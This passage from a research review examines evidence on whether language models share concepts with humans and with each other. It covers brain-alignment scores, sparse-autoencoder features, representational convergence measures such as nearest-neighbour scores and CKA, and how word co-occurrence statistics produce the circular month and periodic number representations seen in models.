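When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages apart, GPT2-XL accounted for only 3% to 4% of the raw variation in brain activity. Two simpler properties, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, explained essentially everything the untrained model could. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reports a similar result across three datasets, with position and word rate explaining more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could. This removes the main reason for thinking that the transformer design is brainlike before training.

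Length, position and one fixed vector per word together explained 81% of the *trained* model's predictive success in one experiment and 90% in another. Sentence structure and the different meanings of ambiguous words added little. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* concludes that word meanings matter more than grammar.

That weakens the case that brains and models process sentences alike more than it weakens the case that they have similar concepts. If fixed word vectors predict brain activity, brains and models have something in common in how they arrange word meanings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared three languages and also found a reliable match between brains and models, which neither next-word prediction nor compression of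 information seemed to explain.

There are several replies to the critics. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data per person, and that complex features might matter more in larger recordings. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* examined the steps by which a transformer combines words, rather than the resulting representations. Different *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words, predicted activity in different brain regions. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match between models and brains is specific to human language, which would be surprising if timing alone explained it.

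In the definition study by Xu and colleagues, sentence length and position could not affect brain activity because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures of objects. The model's representations predicted activity in many visual regions and accounted for considerably more of it than simple word vectors did. The model's representations were worse at predicting activity in early visual regions, which respond to details such as edges and colours.

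I find it hard to see how any such score could settle the matter alone.

 

Neuroscientists already knew the order in which brain regions process an image, so they could check whether the layers of a vision network followed the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable account of how the brain processes language. Without one, researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a language model and the brain share a mechanism or are only superficially correlated.

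### Recognisable features inside models

Researchers can also look for concepts in a model by training a sparse autoencoder on its activity, collecting the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and trying to name what those passages have in common. This method doesn't require asking the model questions or recording anyone's brain activity.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) examined features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One feature responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to text about it in English, Japanese or Russian. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote.

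Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. A feature that responds to one idea across several languages is closer to a concept than one that responds only to a particular word.

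These examples are hard to generalise from because researchers name the features they recognise. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and half of them match no human concept. Someone reading the passages that activate one of those would probably see no pattern and move on. The features that researchers wrote about would look just as humanlike as if nearly all 10,000 matched human concepts. Researchers do find some unfamiliar structure, such as the periodic features some models use to represent numbers, but noticing it can take a mathematical test.

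Labels can also make a feature look simpler than it is. Du and colleagues labelled the dimensions of their maps themselves, and judged 60 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 62 of the human ones easy to interpret. They gave each dimension a single interpretation, although they say each one combines several attributes.

One safeguard is to try the same procedure on something that has learned nothing. When Du and colleagues fitted a map to random representations, they could make no sense of its dimensions, which suggests that the labels weren't just wishful thinking. Sparse autoencoders have done worse on this kind of test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that an automated scoring method rated features from untrained transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. Text has a lot of structure, and some of it remains even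 after the text passes through a random network, so a recognisable feature is not always something the model learned.

Nobody yet knows what share of a model's workings the recognisable features account for. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Recognisable features are good evidence that a model has some humanlike concepts, which counts against the view that everything inside it is untranslatable, but they reveal little about the parts nobody has been able to interpret.

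### Typical and untypical members

People see some members of a category as better examples than others (a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin), and psychologists have measured such judgments since the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic sets of these ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 models.

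The researchers first used a standard program to cluster each model's representations and compared the clusters with human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. For typicality, they measured how close the representation of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, such as "bird". The correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models. BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words, reached 0.38. So the models mostly separated birds from other things, but distances within the category bore little resemblance to people's typicality ratings.

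This may partly reflect how the concepts were measured. A model could use more than the distance between two words' representations when it answers a question. Du and colleagues found that a model's odd-one-out choices matched people better than these distances did, by 0.70 to 0.42 for one model that had seen images, but only by 0.51 to 0.49 for a text-only model. The typicality results also leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because Shani and colleagues needed access to each model's representations.

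Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that models compress information aggressively while people keep more nuance. They score a set of categories by adding together the information needed to tell its items apart and the spread of items within each category. The models' clusters score better than human categories, but they measure the spread in the model's own space, and the clustering program works by making that spread small. Human categories would therefore be at a disadvantage even if people and models organised concepts quite similarly. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a real difference.

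### Senses and movement

Models' concepts also match people's less well when the concepts depend on having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six covered the senses, and five covered movement of different body parts. For "flower", for example, the models rated how much people experience it by smelling and how much by moving their torso.

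The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on movement scales. The six results on the sensory and movement scales all came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, and none came from GPT-3.5, PaLM or Gemini.

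Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision, and Gemini's improvements over PaLM followed a similar but weaker pattern. But the models in each pair also differ in many other ways, and all four are several generations old. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, consider such comparisons useful for separating what language contributes to a concept from what the senses contribute.

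Text carries a surprising amount of sensory information. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensations are. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades through purple into blue. But a model that can judge how similar colours are may still not use colour when nobody has mentioned it, which is where the models in the odd-one-out studies fell short. The ability to process images doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o, which has that ability, agreed with people on 47% of odd-one-out trials about materials, where chance is 33%.

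### Similar results from different learning

In the typicality study, Word2Vec and GloVe recovered the human categories about as well as many modern language models. These two programs, from 2013 and 2014, give each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. They have no attention heads and cannot hold a conversation, and hardly anyone thinks that GloVe learns as a child does. Learners can therefore arrive at the same category boundaries in very different ways, so a match in the finished concepts is weak evidence that the learning was alike.

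A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. When a text-only model lacks a dimension for red, the cause may be its training data rather than how it learns. People blind from birth presumably learn in much the same way as everyone else, but Xu and colleagues note that blind people's knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

If children and models acquired distinctions in the same order and made the same mistakes along the way, that would be better evidence of a shared process than any comparison of finished concepts, especially for models trained on about as much data as a child receives. Shani and colleagues examined 57 versions of one model, OLMo-7B, saved at different points in its training. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly from near zero to about 0.45, then improved slowly while the relevant processing moved from deeper layers towards the middle of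 the network.

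## Checking whether models of different design agree

Agreement between models does not show that either one resembles people, because two models could share concepts that no person would recognise. Agreement still helps to separate the explanations, especially when the models differ in design or when one was trained only on images and the other only on text. Researchers have reported agreement in both cases, but in 2026 several groups found that some of the scores were inflated or measured something much coarser than people had assumed.

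### Two measures of agreement

Separately trained networks don't keep information in the same places. The 500th activation in one network doesn't correspond to the 500th in another, and the networks may not have the same number of activations. Researchers therefore give two networks the same items and compare how each arranges them.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* measures how often two models agree about which items are closest to each other. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items that model A represents most similarly to i, and let N_B(i) be the same list for model B. Then

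score = average over all items of (number of items in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) ÷ k

Suppose k is 3. If model A's nearest neighbours for "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat", and model B's are "wolf", "fox" and "horse", the lists share two out of three words, so "dog" scores 0.67.

Some overlap happens by chance. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbours. If k is 10 and model B's neighbours are random, each has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on model A's list. The expected score is therefore 10 ÷ 1,023, or about 0.0098.

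*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses the strength of every similarity and not just the identity of the nearest items. For each model, researchers make a table K whose entry K(i,j) is the dot product of the representations of items i and j. They centre the table, so that every row and column averages zero, and then calculate

CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) ÷ √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²)

where each sum covers all pairs of items. The result is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. CKA is the stricter measure in one respect. If model B stretched long distances much more than short ones but kept them all in the same order, every nearest neighbour would stay the same, while CKA could fall.

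Both measures can also compare a vision model with a language model. Researchers show the vision model a photograph, give the language model the photograph's caption, and treat the two as one item.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement between models is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of that name. They argued for a strong form of the shared-world explanation, in which networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, whatever their design, training task or type of training data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out what that world is like from either.

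Their main evidence came from 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They measured agreement between language models and vision models by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, and found that language models that predicted text better also agreed better with vision models. This trend was weak when they measured agreement with CKA.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions, and OpenLLaMA, a language model. The score was 0.135, about 14 times the chance level, but the two models typically shared only one or two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

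### Scores that rise by chance

Larger models could also score higher for two reasons unrelated to what they learned, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

One is a network's width, the number of activations in each layer. When a representation has many dimensions and there are few items, each item tends to be far more similar to itself than to any other. Two unrelated tables of similarities then look alike, because both have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For two independent sets of random noise, each with d dimensions and n items, CKA is roughly d ÷ (d + n). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real representations vary in far fewer directions than they have activations, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The nearest-neighbour score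 doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and the number of items.

The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 possible pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100.

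Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images. They repeated the whole procedure on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gave them a threshold t that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − t) ÷ (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below t.

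Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Other measures of overall arrangement lost most of their trend, as CKA did, and the result was similar for video and text. They therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

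The correction mostly removed the tendency for overall agreement between models to rise with their ability. Models could still agree to some extent about the overall arrangement, but the Platonic hypothesis predicts that they will converge as they improve.

### Larger collections of images

The nearest ten out of 1,024 items are roughly the nearest 1%. In such a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle, because nothing more similar is available. Two models can then agree even if they would disagree about finer distinctions.

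Koepke and colleagues tested this by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million images and captions from the web, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When a collection contains more cars, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model might reasonably be one photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in a language model might reasonably be a caption about the same make, so the two don't match.

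Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is an extremely demanding test, but two vision models, or two language models, did much better on it, with scores that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. When the researchers used better captions, which were descriptions of around 500 words that a model wrote for a million Wikipedia images, the image-text scores were higher but still dropped as the collection grew. The image-text score stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%.

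Image and text models therefore agree on broad categories but much less on which items within them are similar. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks the distances between items in each model and correlates the two rankings. When they averaged the representations within each class, the correlation between image and text models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. For individual images, image-text agreement was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

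They also found that newer language models did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, at least when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions are largely responsible. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. The best image-text score in their layer-by-layer comparison was 0.143 with those captions, but passed 0.3 with clear, human-written descriptions of the images. On the most detailed set, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical skill showed no such correlation. These tests used 1,024 items, so they support a trend in broad agreement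 and don't contradict the fall in larger collections.

Size isn't the only thing that affects how closely models agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million weights that learned from text accompanying web images by predicting representations instead of the next word. It scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models, while Qwen2.5-72B, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. If convergence came simply from becoming a better learner, such a small model's lead would be surprising. A training task and training text that suit the comparison seem to help at least as much as size.

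### Attempts to reconcile the results

By the autumn of 2026, accounts differed on whether image and text models share a model of reality, local neighbourhoods, or broad categories. Two papers argued that the disagreement came partly from the measures used.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two differences, the paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure compares *minimum spanning trees*, where each tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item. After correction for chance, more capable models agreed more about which links belong in the tree. When the lengths of the links also had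 to match, agreement was weaker and so was the trend with capability, both locally and globally. On this account, models converge on which things are related but much less on how far apart they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the tree adds much, because most of the agreement that looked global was again local. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that image and text models shared.

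Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction for chance. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this change from the models taken one at a time, so it need not reflect a change in how well the models agree. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best pair, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall to 0.008 to the finer scale of the comparison, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement at the nearest 1% is stable.

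So the disagreement is now narrower than the names Plato and Aristotle suggest. All these groups find that image and text models share neighbours well above chance when a neighbourhood covers about 1% of a collection. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the Platonic hypothesis is that ideal learners would agree on every distance, and nobody has shown anything close to that.

### Agreement between text models

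Language models agree with each other much more than they agree with vision models. On the Wikipedia captions where image-text agreement peaked at 0.143, Herbst and colleagues found that a text-generating model and another developer's text-search model scored around 0.5. Two vision models scored 0.538 with each other. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ranked the distances between captions within an ImageNet class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

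*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) found weaker agreement among 16 models reading ordinary web text. The correlation between the models' distances was about 0.53 overall, but about 0.10 when counting only the nearest 0.5% of items.

Several things could account for the difference. Wu and Khosla included older models such as GPT-2 and compared all models at the next-to-last layer, while Herbst and colleagues searched for the best pair of layers, which never included a final layer. Correlations also tend to be lower among close neighbours, because small disagreements matter more when all the distances are short. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability less well among professionals than in the general population, because professionals are all tall. Wu and Khosla show that their measure can be higher for close neighbours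 than overall, so the low figure wasn't inevitable, but it probably exaggerates how differently models treat similar sentences.

Their other experiments tested what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and another model altered versions. Paraphrasing the sentences reduced the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, but changing "nobody" to "a person" reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. The agreement evidently depends on more than which words are present, but it can stay almost the same when the meaning changes in a way that any reader would notice.

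Wu and Khosla also gave both models lists of invented words with no meaning or sentence structure. The correlation was still 0.31, so some of the agreement between language models does not come from shared concepts.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Comparing models before they are trained can help show how much of their later agreement comes from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 trained language models from eight families with versions of the same designs that had random weights, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

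| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour score (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Training made the models *less* alike on both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the reported agreement is due to architecture, and that the agreement remaining after training comes from shared designs and shared statistics in the data.

The width of the networks probably explains part of the high CKA. Usama and Chang compared models with thousands of activations per layer on only 800 items, and they don't describe a correction for chance. Two unrelated networks with a width of 3,072 would score about 0.79 by the formula for random noise. Training usually concentrates a network's activity in fewer directions. This would reduce the inflation, so CKA could fall even if the models were becoming more alike in other ways.

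However, chance can't explain the nearest-neighbour scores. The untrained models scored 0.592, while the chance level with five neighbours and 800 items is about 0.006. A likely explanation is that some of the structure in text survives even in a random network, which also makes sparse autoencoders hard to trust on untrained transformers. Two untrained networks can therefore both place two problems close together because the problems share most of their words.

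This result makes it unsafe to treat a high score between two transformers as evidence that they learned the same concepts. But it doesn't establish that the agreement between trained models is left over from their design. Training could replace superficial agreement about wording with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning. The models would then agree less than they did before training, even though what they now have in common comes from training. A single score can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

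Measured similarity also depends heavily on the layer. In the trained models, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a correct answer became detectable and 0.274 in the layers after it. Language models seem to be more alike in how they encode a question than in how they produce an answer.

All 14 models were transformers, so the comparison can't show whether the agreement before training depends on that design or would arise between random networks of almost any kind. Researchers need models with a different design to find out how much architecture matters.

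### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

The Mamba architecture handles earlier text differently from a transformer. When a transformer processes a word, its attention heads can use information from every earlier word. Mamba instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new word, selecting which information to keep.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They ran a million tokens of web text through the models and recorded when each feature was active. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it. If a Pythia feature responded to days of the week, for instance, they would look for a Mamba feature that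 responded to the same words.

An average best correlation means little without comparisons, since a search through nearly 600,000 candidates will find some good matches by luck. Wang and colleagues provided several:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
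| Mamba | 0.74 |

Comparing individual neurons instead of autoencoder features showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. This suggests that the high correlations between features don't come from the search alone, although there were fewer neurons to search.

Changing the whole design lowered the average to 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 from retraining the same design from a new random start. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV, another non-transformer design, and report that the results support the same conclusion.

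They also found a similar mechanism in both models. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a language model will often predict "Curie". Transformers do this with one attention head that records which word came before and another that finds the earlier occurrence. Mamba, which has no attention heads, combines neighbouring words, stores the result in its running summary, and can retrieve it at a later word. The steps are much the same, except that Mamba stores the information one word later.

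More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but this is less impressive than it sounds. These were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Even an untrained network could have features like these, because the token's identity is already in its input. Features for more complex ideas mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well than simple ones between two Pythia models, so the lower scores aren't specifically due to Mamba's design.

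A later comparison reports even stronger agreement but provides weaker evidence for it. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) describes 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. Nagaraj and colleagues scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was active. They counted a score above 0.35 as aligned, but the best matches only ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Two features that are each active on 700 tokens and share only 400 of them would score 0.4. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cut-offs after seeing the scores and had no random baseline. None of their matches came close to 1, which is odd given how many near-perfect matches Wang and colleagues found for single tokens.

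### Whether the features are the right units

All feature matching depends on sparse autoencoders finding features stable enough to compare. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

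*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two further problems. Larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss altogether, so no list is complete. A feature in a large autoencoder is also often a combination of features from a smaller one. As a hypothetical example, a feature for Paris might combine one for cities and one for France. There may be no correct list of a model's features, in which case the percentage of features that two models share has no fixed meaning.

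This objection seriously weakens a claim like "99.98% of features are aligned". It weakens Wang and colleagues' result less, because they measured the instability directly. A second autoencoder on the same model reached only 0.81, so nobody should expect Mamba to reach 1. They also used an older type of autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also argues that features which change between runs can still come from the same broader regions of a model's activity.

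Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the rarer features autoencoders miss might differ more between designs.

### The agreement that needs explaining

Text models agree strongly about broad distinctions, and a transformer's features match Mamba's almost as well as they match another transformer's. Shared architecture therefore can't explain most of that match, unless the relevant part is something very general that both designs have. But Pythia, the transformer, and Mamba were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so shared text could still explain the match.

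Agreement between image and text models is weaker than agreement between two language models, and it mostly concerns broad categories. But superficial similarity in the input is less likely to explain it, because a photograph and its caption have no words or pixels in common. DINOv2 also learned without captions, although people still influenced its training images by choosing what to photograph and put online.

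Nobody needs to explain why models have arrived at one complete picture of reality, because the evidence doesn't show that they have.

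## Testing whether training text explains the match

Researchers have tested the shared-text explanation in two main ways. Some worked out mathematically how a model would arrange certain concepts if it used only word counts, then checked whether real models arrange them that way. Others trained many similar models, varying the text, the design or the training task.

### How word counts produce a circle

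Language models tend to represent the months in a circle. If you plot the representations of the twelve months along the two directions in which they vary most, each month is next to the one that follows it, and December is next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that the circle follows from *co-occurrence statistics*, or how often pairs of words appear near each other in a body of text. The circle therefore does not by itself show that a model understands the calendar.

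They start from a table M with a row and a column for every word. Let P(i,j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words taken from the text consists of i and j, and let P(i) be the share of such pairs that word i accounts for. Then

M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) ÷ ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. It is 1 if they appear together three times as often as chance predicts.

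Any table of this kind is a sum of simple patterns called *eigenvectors*. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, a number that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Programs such as Word2Vec, which give every word a fixed vector, approximately learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along a pattern is its entry in that pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue.

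Suppose now that the entry for two words depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In an invented table for the four seasons, for example, each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
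| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

It has four patterns:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them, and centring the vectors (subtracting their average) removes it. The two patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.8 are then the largest. After scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8, winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie on a circle in seasonal order. The weak fourth pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen the same saddle in real models'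 representations of the months.

Karkada and colleagues proved that this works for any number of evenly spaced words around a cycle. They checked the assumption on English Wikipedia, using its 25,000 most common words, and found that how often two months appeared together depended mainly on the time between them. The predicted shape closely matched both simple word vectors and the representations inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The same approach predicts an open curve for the years from 1700 to 2020, because years don't repeat. For US states, a table based only on the distances between them predicted patterns that vary slowly across the map, and the researchers found similar patterns in the models.

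The proof covers word vectors but not language models, which also use context. For example, the word vector for "May" lies off the circle because the word also expresses possibility. The language model's representation of "May" is also off the circle when the prompt is just the name of the month, but when the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

### Removing the month pairs

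If the circle came only from how often months appear with each other, removing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues imitated deleting every sentence that mentions two months by setting the table's entries for all pairs of months to 0, the value that chance predicts. They then recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 numbers per word, far fewer than they would need to reproduce the table exactly. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original entries.

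The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "beach" does the reverse, so each month's position can come from how often it appears near words that aren't months. The more seasonal words the table contains, the larger the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns, and the less it matters if the 144 entries that link months to months are changed. Even a table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words produced the circle without any month pairs. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not produce it, since those words don't vary with the seasons.

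Deleting the most relevant sentences is therefore a poor test of whether a model learned a concept from text. A model's concept of the months can come from thousands of sentences about skiing and beaches, so someone who deleted only the most relevant sentences and saw no change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the concept didn't come from text.

### A pattern in every model that only some can use

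The results for months suggest that training text explains most of the match and that the learner hardly matters, but the results for numbers suggest a different conclusion. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary.

They took the vectors for these numbers in order and used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each interval. The vectors repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, whether they came from transformers, from other designs such as Mamba, or from simple word-vector methods such as GloVe. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, made without any model, repeated at the same intervals. People write round numbers more often than others, for instance, so the counts rise at every multiple of ten.

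A repeating pattern could mean that a model has sorted the numbers by their last digit, which would be useful for arithmetic. To find out, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the remainder after dividing by 10 from each number's vector. They scored the probe so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. For T possible remainders, the score is

100 × (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

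They trained several networks, most with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The transformer scored 85, which means the probe was right about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text as Mamba does, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of network that also carries a running memory from word to word, scored at chance, as did the list of raw counts. But the LSTM's pattern at intervals of ten was stronger than the transformer's.

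A simple construction, adapted from Fu and colleagues' proof, shows how a pattern can be strong and still be useless. Place each number on a line at

position = (last digit) + B × (number of complete tens)

If B is 0.005, every number ending in 3 lies between 3 and 3.5, and every number ending in 4 lies between 4 and 4.5. A linear probe can separate the groups by cutting the line in nine places. If B is 20, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 lie at 3, 23 and 43, with numbers that have other last digits between them, so nine cuts can no longer separate the groups. The part that repeats every ten numbers is the same in both cases, but in the second the spread within each group is much larger than the repeating part. Fu and colleagues found the same problem in the LSTM, whose repeating pattern lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied widely.

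Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. The researchers then added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. This raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39, still well below the transformer's. The *optimiser*, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, also mattered. The transformer scored 85 with a recent optimiser called Muon, but 72 with AdamW, which the researchers also used for the LSTM.

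The training text was therefore enough to produce the visible pattern but not the usable one. The type of learner made a large difference, but that difference has no obvious connection to how humanlike the learner is. Gated DeltaNet and the LSTM both take in words one at a time and carry a memory forward, as a human listener must, yet only one of them developed the usable pattern.

Fu and colleagues compare these results to convergent evolution in animals. In that comparison, the LSTM's pattern is more like the eyespot on a butterfly's wing, which resembles an eye but can't form an image, than like an octopus's eye. Measures of agreement between models can miss this difference, because two networks can show the same conspicuous pattern even when it is usefully arranged in only one of them.

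### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and changed what it could learn from the text. In one version, they left every word in place but replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. This kept the number sequences realistic but broke the connection between each number and the words around it. The score fell from 85.4 to 28.8.

| Change to the training data | Score for remainders after dividing by 10 |
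|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

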